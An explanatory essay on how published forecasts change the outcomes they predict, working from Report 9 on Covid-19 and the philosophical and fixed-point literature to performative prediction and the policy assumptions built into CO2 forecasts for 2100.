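# How long-range forecasts change the outcomes they predict, and what this means for climate and carbon policy

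## What it means for a forecast to change its own outcome

Forecast feedback is the effect of a published forecast on the outcome it predicts. People who believe a forecast may act on it in ways that make the predicted outcome more or less likely. Philosophers call this reflexive prediction, and computer scientists call it performative prediction. Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). The effect matters for climate policy because governments use forecasts of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions and warming to set decades-long carbon taxes and emissions caps, which are meant to change those emissions.

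### An epidemic forecast in March 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team led by the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson at Imperial College London published computer projections of the Covid-19 epidemic in Report 9 (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which examined how far measures such as social distancing could cut deaths and the demand for hospital care. The team projected that, with no control measures, the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain, with deaths peaking after about three months, according to CEBM's *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020). BusinessLIVE's *Sobering study on Covid-19 has UK ramping up controls* (2020) reported that even the government's existing plan, which relied on home isolation without wider restrictions, could lead to 250,000 deaths.

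Feedback runs through publication, belief, decision and outcome. Britain went through all four steps within weeks. The government's scientific advisers discussed the report on the day it came out. One graph compared the projected demand for intensive care beds with the number of beds. Some advisers may have grasped the size of the gap only then, a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Birch that *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) takes up. The government told people to cut social contact the day the report came out, and a compulsory lockdown followed on 23 March. According to Truth or Fiction (2020), Ferguson told a parliamentary committee on 25 March that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000.

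That was too low, but first-wave deaths also came nowhere near 510,000. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports the official inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented 23,000 deaths in England, or 48% of the first-wave total, which implies a total of about 48,000. Critics called the model too pessimistic. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think this scepticism may have made ministers more reluctant to order a short second lockdown in the autumn. If so, the apparent failure of one forecast weakened belief in the next.

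Nobody can say exactly how much of the gap the forecast itself caused. Official measures account for some of it and errors in the model may account for some more, while people in many places had started avoiding each other before any rule required it. Even the estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths comes from modelling by Ferguson's own team, and Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, quotes two professors who object to treating it as historical fact. Most modellers of the period did not try to represent how people would react. A review of 276 studies of Covid interventions, cited in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (2026), found that only 38% attempted to include human behaviour.

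### Self-fulfilling, self-defeating and conditional forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the effect its best-known name in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He described a fictional bank in 1932 that is solvent until its depositors hear a rumour that it cannot pay and ruin it by withdrawing their savings. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then "makes the originally false conception come true". The prophet can then cite the ruined bank as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, Merton described the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. This is the usual worry with warnings about epidemics or warming.

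Merton's definition covers only predictions that start out false, and it does not settle how large the effect has to be. Roger Buck tried to tighten it in 1963, with a wheat forecast as the example. An economist foresees a glut and a fall in the price; growers believe it and put their land to other uses; the glut never comes. Buck called a prediction reflexive under four conditions, which Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, lays out:

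- It would have had a different truth value if its publication status (public or private) had been different.
- That status was causally necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs that moved them.
- They believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they known of it.
- Something about the publication or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

In 1973 George Romanos replaced this list with a single test, which does not mention belief. To be reflexive, a prediction must come true or false partly because of how someone worded and spread it. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argued that Romanos was still too strict in requiring publication to be sufficient to bring the event about. Kopec imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will toss coins. Jones wins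 only if all ten coins favor him, so his chance is less than 0.1%. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, which raises his chance above 99.9%. Romanos's test excludes this prediction because the announcement did not guarantee that Jones would win, and that seems plainly wrong. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event.

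The philosophers disagree about how large the effect must be and whether it must work through people believing the forecast. Harel agrees with Buck that belief is necessary, and offers a counterexample to Romanos and Kopec. A scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors who don't care whether the prediction is true find it newsworthy and print stories about it, which makes it true. Harel does not think this is the same kind of case as the wheat growers. The dispute about belief hardly matters for CO2, since a published emissions forecast leads to a carbon tax only if somebody takes it seriously. The size of the effect matters more. Publishing a forecast for 2060 shifts the odds that it comes true rather than switching it from true to false. Kopec's version fits this and gives usable definitions. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it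 makes its outcome more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes its outcome less likely. Buck's requirement that something be unexpected fits badly, because climate scientists generally expect governments to respond to their projections, and many hope they will.

Publishing a forecast can also change how strongly its outcome supports the hypothesis behind it. In another of Kopec's examples, three voters each toss a coin between candidates X and Y, and an analyst predicts a win for X from the hypothesis that voter A will choose X. If the analyst keeps quiet, a win for X is three times as probable when the hypothesis is true (3/4) as when it is false (1/4), so the win is decent evidence for the hypothesis. If the analyst announces the prediction and this persuades only voter B to choose X, the win is just twice as probable when the hypothesis is true. If instead the announcement leads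 B and C to choose X whenever A chooses Y, a win for X is certain when the hypothesis is false, so it counts against the hypothesis. In a further variant, the win is four times as probable when the hypothesis is true. To correct for a forecast's influence on its outcome, one therefore has to know how people reacted, not just that the forecast had an influence.

A conditional forecast avoids part of the problem by giving a separate prediction for each action people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified epidemic in which the government orders distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any single probability is then wrong, because a high one leads to distancing and few cases, while a low one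 leads to no distancing and many cases. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the government does. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the named action. If the forecast frightens people into staying at home without an order, the prediction of many cases without distancing is wrong too.

Report 9 was conditional in this sense. It projected 510,000 deaths if nobody did anything, so van Basshuysen and colleagues deny that this was a self-defeating prediction in the strict sense. They argue that the report influenced which of its several projections the real epidemic came to resemble. The report looked wrong mainly to readers who overlooked the condition that nobody would act.

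### When feedback occurs

A forecast can change its own outcome only if people believe it, some of those people can affect the outcome, and they have enough time to do so. Most people believe a rain forecast, and many act on it by taking an umbrella, but carrying one doesn't affect whether it rains. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes such feedback loops as less common in weather prediction than in fields such as medical diagnosis.

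A forecast can change its own outcome if people can affect the thing predicted, even when that thing is a physical event. Harel describes a physicist who correctly calculates that, given existing technology, an asteroid will strike the Earth in 100 days. An engineer hears of the prediction and invents a way to stop the asteroid. Merton, by contrast, thought that only predictions about society could have this effect, and remarked that predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern drew a similar line between society and nature in 1928, when he argued that public economic forecasts must fail.

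Drought forecasts don't change whether it rains, but they can change how much water is left in a reservoir, because users respond to them. Users who expect a shortage may cut back, leaving more water than predicted, or draw more while they can, leaving less. *Forecasting in the presence of expectations* (2016) shows how predictions of water availability go wrong if the forecaster models only the physical supply or only users' behaviour. CO2 is similar, in that physics and chemistry determine how it behaves in the air, while the amount entering the air depends on taxes, investments and habits.

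Whether a forecast makes its outcome more or less likely depends on how people react to it. In one hospital example from Fybish and Susnjak, doctors who see a high predicted risk of readmission arrange follow-up care, which prevents the readmission. In another, doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw treatment, which can cause the death. A favorable forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. An interviewee in *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024) blames the 1970 British election upset on Labour voters who expected a landslide and did not bother to vote, though that is one person's explanation.

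A forecast of high CO2 emissions could help prevent those emissions or help cause them. It may frighten governments into taxing carbon, or it may convince each government that the others will not cut, so that restraint looks pointless. In *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* (2017), Kopec argues that the standard model of climate negotiations, in which every country gains by leaving the effort to others, may predict well partly because it is self-fulfilling. Ortmann and Veit, in *Theory Roulette*, accept that the problem is real but find Kopec's remedies lacking. Kopec's argument shows that a pessimistic forecast need not work as a warning, but it does not measure how often such forecasts discourage negotiators from cutting emissions.

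### Emissions, concentration and carbon prices

Emissions are a flow, measured as the tonnes of CO2 that enter the air each year, currently around 40 billion from human activity. Concentration is a stock, measured as the share of the air that is CO2, in parts per million (ppm). It rose from about 280 ppm before industrialisation to more than 420 ppm in the 2020s. Oceans, plants and soils take up roughly half of each year's emissions, and the rest stays in the air. Every 7.8 billion tonnes that stay there add about 1 ppm, so a year's emissions raise the concentration by about 2.6 ppm. CO2 accumulates because part of that increase persists for many centuries. If emissions fell by a tenth next year, the concentration would still rise by about 2.3 ppm.

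A carbon price is the cost of emitting a tonne of CO2, and governments can create one in two ways. A carbon tax fixes the price and lets firms and households decide how much to emit. Emissions trading fixes the quantity by issuing a limited number of allowances, which firms buy and sell at a market price. A forecast can affect the outcome differently under each system. Suppose a forecast of booming demand for fossil fuels leads power companies to expect scarce allowances. If the cap stays binding, the allowance price rises and total emissions remain at the cap. Under a tax, the price stays the same and any reaction to the forecast changes emissions instead. Governments can change either policy, and past data on how emitters responded may then be misleading, a problem economists call the Lucas critique.

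A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability, while a scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, usually without a probability. A baseline is the path of emissions that modellers assume if governments adopt no climate policy, or none beyond what exists. Boeken and colleagues count the temperature projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, as conditional forecasts, because each belongs to a stated pollution scenario. The 510,000 deaths projected in Report 9 were the epidemic equivalent of a baseline, and a climate baseline is just as easy to mistake for a plain forecast.

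### Why decades make the difference

Epidemic forecasters have one simple defence. Boeken and colleagues point to a 2021 Covid project that kept to horizons so brief that new health measures would barely affect the numbers. The same defence is available for CO2, but it is of little use to anyone setting a tax, as some rough arithmetic shows. Take a forecast that emissions will stay at 40 billion tonnes a year for thirty years, which would raise the concentration by about 77 ppm. Suppose its publication persuades governments to cut emissions in a straight line to zero over the same period. After one year the concentration is 0.04 ppm below the forecast, which is negligible. After ten years it is about 4 ppm below, and after thirty about 38 ppm, half the predicted rise. The gap grows with the square of the elapsed time, because the cuts deepen every year and their effects add up. (The calculation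 holds the share that stays in the air at one half, which is only approximately right.)

Over thirty years, parliaments can pass laws and owners can replace many of their power stations and vehicles. A week's delay mattered in the response to COVID-19 in March 2020, but a carbon tax introduced five years after the forecast that prompted it still has twenty-five years to lower emissions and make that forecast wrong.

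## When a public forecast can still come true

A forecaster who expects a high CO2 forecast to lead to a carbon tax can account for the tax and publish a lower number. But the lower forecast gives governments less reason to act, so they may do less than the forecaster assumed, leaving CO2 above the new forecast. Each further correction has the same problem. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether these corrections ever end.

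### Morgenstern's objection

Oskar Morgenstern claimed that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). He wrote a book on economic forecasting, *Wirtschaftsprognose*, during a stay at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. He also dismissed the curves that the Harvard Economic Service used to forecast business conditions, because he thought an economy too complex for such regular patterns. His objection to widely accepted forecasts would apply even to much better curves.

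Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes takes a train towards Dover but can get off early at Canterbury. If Moriarty expects him at Dover, Holmes should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work that out and go to Canterbury, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover. Two equally clever men can repeat this reasoning forever. Morgenstern thought that economic forecasters faced the same problem, and that it got worse when more than two people were involved.

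Holmes has a reason to make Moriarty's forecast wrong, but most people who respond to an economic forecast don't care whether it turns out to be right, which weakens the analogy. A wheat grower who hears that prices will fall plants somewhat less wheat, depending on how far they are expected to fall. If reactions are limited and depend on the number published, there may be a number that produces exactly the reaction needed to make it true.

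### The fixed-point argument

Two papers in 1954 proved that there is usually a forecast that will still come true after it is made public. Grunberg and Modigliani analysed the price of a commodity in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon analysed election polls, which can draw voters towards the predicted winner (a bandwagon effect) or the predicted loser (an underdog effect).

Grunberg and Modigliani asked whether someone who could make a correct private forecast, which is kept secret and so doesn't affect the outcome, could also make a correct public one. Palacio-Vera (2023) sets out their model in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. Suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect, which depends on the published forecast, P. This makes the actual price, p, a function of the forecast, p = R(P), where R is called the reaction function.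 A public forecast P\* is correct, or self-consistent, if R(P\*) = P\*. At least one such forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, and bounded, meaning that outcomes stay within a finite range.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain Simon's version with a drawing of a square. The bottom edge shows the published forecast, from 0% to 100% of the vote, and the left edge shows the actual result on the same scale. A dashed diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right marks where the result equals the forecast. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the result that would follow each forecast. It starts on or above the diagonal, since no result can be below 0%, and ends on or below it, since no result can exceed 100%. If the curve is unbroken, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes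 true.

In algebra, R(P) − P is zero or positive at the left edge and zero or negative at the right. If it is continuous, it must equal zero at some point, by the intermediate value theorem. Some forecasts consist of several numbers, such as the CO2 concentration in each decade to 2100, and for these the proof needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, any continuous function from a closed, bounded and convex set into itself maps at least one point to itself.

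Both conditions matter. If the outcome were always 10 units higher than the forecast, the line would run parallel to the diagonal and never meet it. This can't happen with CO2, because there is only so much fossil carbon to burn. Continuity is less certain, because governments often either adopt a policy or don't.

### An invented forecast for 2100

Suppose that without new policy the CO2 concentration will reach 700 ppm in 2100. Governments are content with 450 ppm, and for each ppm by which the published forecast exceeds 450 they take action that removes k ppm from the level in 2100. For a forecast F above 450, the outcome is

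R(F) = 700 − k(F − 450),

and for any lower forecast it is 700. Setting R(F) equal to F gives the self-consistent forecast, (700 + 450k)/(1 + k).

With k = 0.5, the self-consistent forecast is about 617 ppm. That is 167 ppm above the tolerable level, so governments remove half of the excess, about 83 ppm, and the concentration falls from 700 ppm to 617. With k = 1.2, it is about 564 ppm. That is only 114 ppm above the tolerable level, but governments respond more strongly to each ppm of excess and remove about 136 ppm.

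A forecaster who ignores feedback will publish 700 and, with k = 0.5, see an outcome of 575. The table shows the successive forecasts if this forecaster could rerun the century from the same starting point, publishing each outcome as the next forecast. In the last column, the forecaster instead moves only halfway from the old forecast to the outcome.

| Forecast published | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.2, moving halfway |
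|---|---|---|---|
| First | 700 | 700 | 700 |
| Second | 575 | 400 | 550 |
| Third | 637.5 | 700 | 565 |
| Fourth | 606.25 | 400 | 563.5 |
| Self-consistent forecast | 616.7 | 563.6 | 563.6 |

With k = 0.5, the forecasts alternate above and below 617, and each miss is half the size of the one before. With k = 1.2, they never settle. A forecast of 700 frightens governments into cutting CO2 to 400, and a forecast of 400 then reassures them so fully that the level goes back to 700. Starting closer to 564 doesn't help, because each round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2 until the forecasts swing between 700 and 400 again.

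Roger Buck, whose wheat example set off much of the philosophical debate, missed the difference between these two cases. He took the 1954 theorem to mean that a correct public forecast is possible if the sequence of corrected forecasts converges. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) called this an "admittedly tempting mistake". Their theorem concerns whether a self-consistent forecast exists, and 564 is self-consistent even though republishing never reaches it. A forecaster who knows k can calculate 564 and publish it straight away. One who doesn't know k could reach it by correcting the forecast in smaller steps, as the last column shows, but would have to run the century several times.

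Palacio-Vera calls the information requirements for a self-consistent forecast stringent, because the forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief gives a different k, and so a different self-consistent forecast. If k is 1.2 when everybody is convinced, and doubts about the forecaster halve the reaction, then k falls to 0.6 and the right number to publish is 606 instead of 564. A forecaster who thinks k is 0.5 when it is really 1.2 will publish 617, and the outcome will be 500. A forecaster who is unsure how policymakers will react faces a trade-off between bias and variance, according to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023).

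An early extension of the theorem showed a similar sensitivity. In 1964 Rothschild put public forecasts into the "cobweb" model of farm prices, in which high prices lead farmers to plant more, the larger crop lowers the next price, and farmers then plant less. Palacio-Vera reports that with perfect public forecasts the price settled in shrinking cycles, provided the market was stable to begin with. With imperfect forecasts the price never reached equilibrium.

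### When policy switches on at a threshold

The reaction in the 700 ppm example is smooth, but legislatures vote yes or no. Suppose governments adopt a carbon tax only if the forecast for 2100 exceeds 600 ppm, and the level will be 550 ppm with the tax and 700 ppm without it. Any forecast above 600 then leads to 550, and any forecast of 600 or less leads to 700, so no single number can come true. In the drawing, the curve jumps over the diagonal at 600 without touching it. The most accurate public forecast is a number just above 600, which will be wrong by about 50 ppm.

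In a 1998 letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, the cosmologist John Barrow called Simon's 1954 argument invalid because Brouwer's theorem does not apply to discrete things like choices. He was right about the mathematics, since a vote count can only change in whole numbers. How much this matters depends on the size of the jumps. Where the reaction line jumps across the diagonal, the two ends of the jump lie on opposite sides, so one end must be within half the jump's length of the diagonal. In an election with a million voters who respond one at a time, the unavoidable error is at most half a vote. With one tax that removes 150 ppm, it could be as much as 75 ppm.

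*Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* makes a more general objection, arguing that Simon's conclusion rests on assumptions about society and not on mathematics. That seems fair, since Brouwer's theorem cannot establish whether people react smoothly to forecasts. But the proof still holds for cases in which they do, so the objection refutes only the interpretation that it guarantees a result for every public forecast. The dispute went on for decades. Richard Henshel published a "social psychological critique" of the theorem in 1995, and Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

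A public forecast can still match the expected outcome when it is uncertain whether governments will act. Suppose the chance of a tax rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 550 ppm to certainty at 650. The expected level in 2100 is 700 minus 150 times that chance, which falls smoothly as the forecast rises. At a forecast of 610, the chance of a tax is 60%, so the expected level is 700 − 90 = 610.

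The forecast of 610 ppm is right only on average, because the actual level will be either 550 or 700. Publishing a 60% chance of 550 and a 40% chance of 700 would be more informative, provided that governments reacted to it in the same way. If the chance of a tax climbs smoothly from zero to certainty as the forecast rises from 599 to 601 ppm, a self-consistent forecast still exists, at about 600.3, but lowering it by 1 ppm cuts the chance of a tax by 50 percentage points. No climate model can forecast 2100 that precisely.

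Having many governments helps a public forecast come true more than having one unpredictable government does. If 150 governments could each remove 1 ppm, and the forecast levels above which they would act were spread evenly between 550 and 650 ppm, the level in 2100 would fall in steps of 1 ppm. Each government would still either act or not, but a forecast near 610 ppm would be within about half a ppm of the actual level. Emissions depend on many governments, but a few large ones account for so much of the total that some of the steps would be big.

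Uncertainty does not always make a correct public forecast possible. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty, rather than a single market. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. So Grunberg and Modigliani's result does not carry over to every realistic economy.

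### More than one forecast that comes true

When people react against a forecast, the outcome falls as the forecast rises, so the line can cross the diagonal, where outcome equals forecast, only once. It may cross several times if people go along with the forecast, because the line then slopes upwards. In Kopec's account of climate negotiations, governments that expect others to fail see no point in trying, which would produce an upward-sloping line.

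Suppose that a forecast of 550 ppm or less for 2100 convinces each government that the others are cutting emissions, so they all cut and the actual level is 500. A forecast of 650 or more convinces them that the effort has failed, and the level is 700. Between 550 and 650, each extra ppm in the forecast adds 2 ppm to the outcome. Forecasts of 500, 600 and 700 would all come true, but 600 is unstable. If forecasters publish each outcome as the next forecast, starting from 610 gives 620, 640, 680 and then 700, while starting from 590 gives 580, 560, 520 and then 500.

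A forecaster who understands how a forecast changes its outcome can publish either 500 or 700 ppm and be right. Accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other, though the 200 ppm difference matters far more to everybody than the forecaster's record does. Similarly, a forecast that Merton's bank will survive can come true, and so can a forecast that it will fail.

Palacio-Vera's model offers a way to tell which situation one is in. It contains two kinds of people, whom he calls hermits and trackers. Hermits do the opposite of what they expect others to do, helping when the common good is in danger and leaving the job to others when it isn't. Trackers help if they expect others to help. Everyone revises their expectations after each forecasting error.

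If a significant share of the group are hermits, there is a stable equilibrium, and a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. The forecaster then doesn't need to know how far people will believe the forecast, which relaxes one of Grunberg and Modigliani's assumptions. If everyone is a tracker, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even when no correct private forecast was possible, and the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility. Governments in climate negotiations probably include both types, and nobody has measured the mixture well enough to predict which crossing point a given forecast would lead to.

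### Performative prediction

The 1954 papers dealt with one forecast of one quantity, but a bank's credit model makes a prediction for every applicant, and each prediction can affect its own outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, give the example of borrowers who are charged more interest because a model rates them as likely to default, which makes default more likely. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt built a general theory of such cases, called performative prediction. It replaces the reaction function with a distribution map, which gives the whole pattern of data that would result from using each possible model.

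The theory has two standards for a good model. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that appeared after people started using it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that contradicts what they already think. A model is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error when each candidate is tested on the data its own use would produce. Stability is easy to check by collecting the data, fitting a new model and seeing whether it does better. Optimality is much harder to check because it depends on what would have happened under models that nobody used.

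Repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data is the equivalent of republishing the last outcome. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the greatest distance the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards as the model moves away from its best setting, and β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of that error. Each round multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the 700 ppm example, with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is k, so the condition becomes k < 1. The remaining distance is multiplied by k each round, which is why the misses halve when k = 0.5.

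In the threshold example, the optimal single-number forecast is not stable. A forecast just above 600 ppm has the smallest error, because it leads to the tax and a level of 550, a miss of only 50. Anyone who sees that level will conclude that 550 would have been a better forecast, but publishing 550 means no tax and a level of 700. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which reduces error by fitting the world as it is, from steering, which reduces error by moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. Here steering leads to a carbon tax, but with a different reaction function it could just as easily lead to 700 ppm, if that were the more predictable outcome.

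### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

The fixed-point theorem proves that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it, and it doesn't apply when a small change in the forecast can make people's reactions jump. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) avoids both problems by using calibrated forecasts, which are correct on average. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance on many occasions, the event happens on 30% of them. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently, however abruptly people react, as long as outcomes stay within a bounded range.

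His method works by trial and error. The forecaster publishes a forecast, people react, the outcome occurs, and the forecaster uses the misses so far to choose the next forecast. One algorithm he uses, K29, adds up all past misses, weighting each by how similar its circumstances and forecast were to those being considered. It then looks for a forecast at which the positive and negative misses cancel. If outcomes have been too high for every possible forecast, it picks the highest one. After n rounds, the forecaster keeps all n forecasting rules used so far and picks one at random for each new forecast. The average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if an opponent such as Holmes chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

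In the threshold example, suppose the forecaster randomly publishes exactly 600 ppm one time in three and slightly more than 600 the other two times. The outcome is 700 after the lower forecast and 550 after the higher one, so the average is 600, which matches the forecasts. Someone who looked at the two forecasts separately could still see that each is wrong, and Perdomo's guarantee in such cases covers only checks that treat almost identical forecasts almost identically. Climate forecasts are so imprecise that no practical check could tell the two forecasts apart.

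These forecasts are calibrated but useless, because they are always about 600 ppm while the outcome switches between 550 and 700, so they explain none of the variation. Their mean squared error is about 5,000, which means a typical miss of about 70 ppm. A forecaster who always publishes a number just above 600 is wrong by about 50 ppm every time, so the mean squared error is only about 2,500.

Perdomo's own example is more extreme. An event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. No single forecast is right, but a random mixture of 50% and very slightly more is calibrated. Its squared error is about 0.25, no better than guessing at a coin toss and the worst that any forecast could achieve in this situation. Always forecasting 0% gives a squared error of 0.01, and the event happens 1% of the time. Always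 forecasting 100% gives the same error, but the event happens 99% of the time. If the event were 3°C of warming, a forecaster who cared only about squared error would be indifferent between almost certainly preventing it and almost certainly causing it. Perdomo notes that one can change the measure of success to reward good outcomes, but then it no longer measures accuracy alone.

### A single forecast of 2100

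Perdomo's guarantee requires the forecaster to publish, see the outcome and adjust n times while the public's way of reacting stays the same. This is reasonable for a hospital that predicts readmissions for thousands of patients a year, but the year 2100 will happen only once. In the threshold example, a single random draw gives a forecast that is either 100 ppm too low or 50 ppm too high, and being right on average over many centuries does not help. The draw would also decide whether the world got a carbon tax.

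By a rough calculation, his bound guarantees a small average error only after many rounds. Suppose outcomes can range over 300 ppm and the forecaster wants 95% confidence that the average error is below 10 ppm. For the simplest check, that forecasts and outcomes match overall, the bound requires more than 50,000 rounds. Worst-case bounds like this are usually loose, and a real forecaster might need far fewer. With one round, though, the bound on the error is over 2,000 ppm, many times the whole range, so it rules out no possible error.

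Forecasters could look for repetition elsewhere, for example in annual emissions forecasts for many countries, which produce a steady supply of outcomes. But the way a finance ministry revises its budget after a forecast for next year may not show how parliaments will react to a forecast for the end of the century. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that plenty of data may not be enough. If a fixed rule always turns the same inputs into the same forecast, researchers generally cannot separate the forecast's effect from that of the inputs. Suppose that high forecasts go with rapid economic growth. If emissions then turn out lower than forecast, the forecast may have prompted a policy, or the growth may have brought cleaner technology.

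They identify conditions under which the two can be separated, such as some randomness in the forecasts. A bank can add a little randomness to its credit scores, but the IPCC is unlikely to do the same with its warming projections. Applying what was learned under one forecasting rule to another also produces errors, which grow with the strength of the feedback and the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

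The remaining option for a forecaster who wants to publish one number for 2100 is modelling. The forecaster has to estimate k from past policy decisions and from theory, solve for the self-consistent forecast, and report how much the result depends on the estimate. If k could be between 0.5 and 1.2, the self-consistent forecast could be between 564 and 617 ppm. That range includes only uncertainty about politics, not uncertainty about the climate or the economy.

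Forecasters will also revise their numbers for 2100 many times before then, and k will shrink towards zero as 2100 approaches, because cuts take decades to add up and the same reaction removes fewer ppm the later it starts. The feedback is therefore strongest now, and forecasters who want to inform a tax have to deal with it unless they publish a separate forecast for each policy and leave the choice to governments.

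## What CO2 forecasts assume about future policy

Anyone who forecasts the CO2 concentration in 2100 has to assume something about what governments will do before then. Carbon taxes, subsidies and bans could change the concentration by hundreds of ppm, so forecasters who agree about population, technology and the climate can still publish very different numbers. These policy assumptions matter to people who act on a forecast, because one that is useful for planning a city's sea wall can be misleading when a parliament is voting on a carbon tax.

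### Four treatments of future policy

Forecasters can assume that governments will have no climate policy, keep today's policies unchanged, change their policies as experts expect, or do whatever it takes to meet a target. The previous section's invented forecast for 2100, in the version where governments remove half of the excess over 450 ppm, shows how much the results can differ. Suppose also that the CO2 concentration would reach 740 ppm without the laws already in force, instead of 700 ppm.

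| Assumption about policy | Level in 2100 | What the number is good for | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 740 ppm | Measuring what all climate policy achieves | Predicting the future, or judging one new law |
| Current policy, unchanged | 700 ppm | Measuring what a new law would add | Predicting the future, since laws change |
| Policy as experts expect it | 617 ppm | Planning by people who can't affect global emissions | Deciding whether to adopt a policy |
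| Whatever meets the target | 450 ppm | Working out the carbon price the target requires | Judging whether governments will meet the target |

A no-policy forecast gets harder to construct as policies accumulate, because the modeller has to estimate a world without laws that have already changed which power stations exist and what solar panels cost. Using a no-policy forecast as the baseline also exaggerates the effect of a new law. A ministry that measures its proposed tax against a no-policy forecast of 740 ppm credits the tax with a 40 ppm reduction that older laws will achieve anyway.

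Holding current policy fixed corrects this, but the modeller has to decide what "unchanged" means for the next 75 years, because subsidies expire and inflation reduces the real value of a tax set in dollars.

The expected-policy forecast is the best guide for an engineer designing a sea wall or an insurer in a small country, but it is not a sound basis for governments of large emitters to decide whether to act. The 617 ppm already includes an 83 ppm reduction from cuts they have yet to make, and a minister who takes the number as given may see less reason to make them. Expected policy also affects the US estimate of the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage done by one more tonne of CO2, because that estimate is based partly on a survey in which experts allowed for future policy.

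A target forecast starts from a chosen atmospheric concentration, such as 450 ppm, and works back to the taxes and technologies that would produce it. It can show that a target is very expensive, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to pay for it. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes several of these kinds of outlook together.

### A no-policy forecast from 1983

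The US National Academy of Sciences published an early no-policy forecast with probabilities in its 1983 report *Changing Climate*. In the chapter *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, Nordhaus and Yohe complained that earlier scenario studies left policymakers unsure whether a "high" scenario had one chance in ten or one in a hundred. They wanted to give each path a probability.

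Their model described the world economy in a few equations. Output depends on labour, fossil fuels and other energy. Fossil fuels become more expensive as the cheap deposits run out, and firms then use less of them or switch to other energy. In the central estimate, 47% of the carbon released by burning fossil fuels stays in the air at first, and the deep oceans then absorb a thousandth of the CO2 in the air each year.

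Nordhaus and Yohe picked ten uncertain inputs, including population growth, productivity growth and the ease of replacing fossil fuels with other energy. They gave each input a low, middle and high value, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and ran a random sample of 1,000 of the 59,049 possible combinations. They based the low and high values mostly on disagreements between published studies. They widened some of the ranges by almost half, because experts tend to follow one another and so look more certain than they should.

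In a sample of 100 runs, the CO2 level in 2100 was 770 ppm in the median run, 540 ppm in the run at the 5th percentile and 1,440 ppm in the run at the 95th. The runs were ranked by total emissions up to 2050, so these are not exactly the percentiles of the level in 2100. The estimated chance that CO2 would reach 600 ppm, roughly twice the pre-industrial level, before 2050 was one in four. The ease of replacing fossil fuels, which modellers had mostly ignored, contributed most to the spread. Population growth contributed about a fifth as much.

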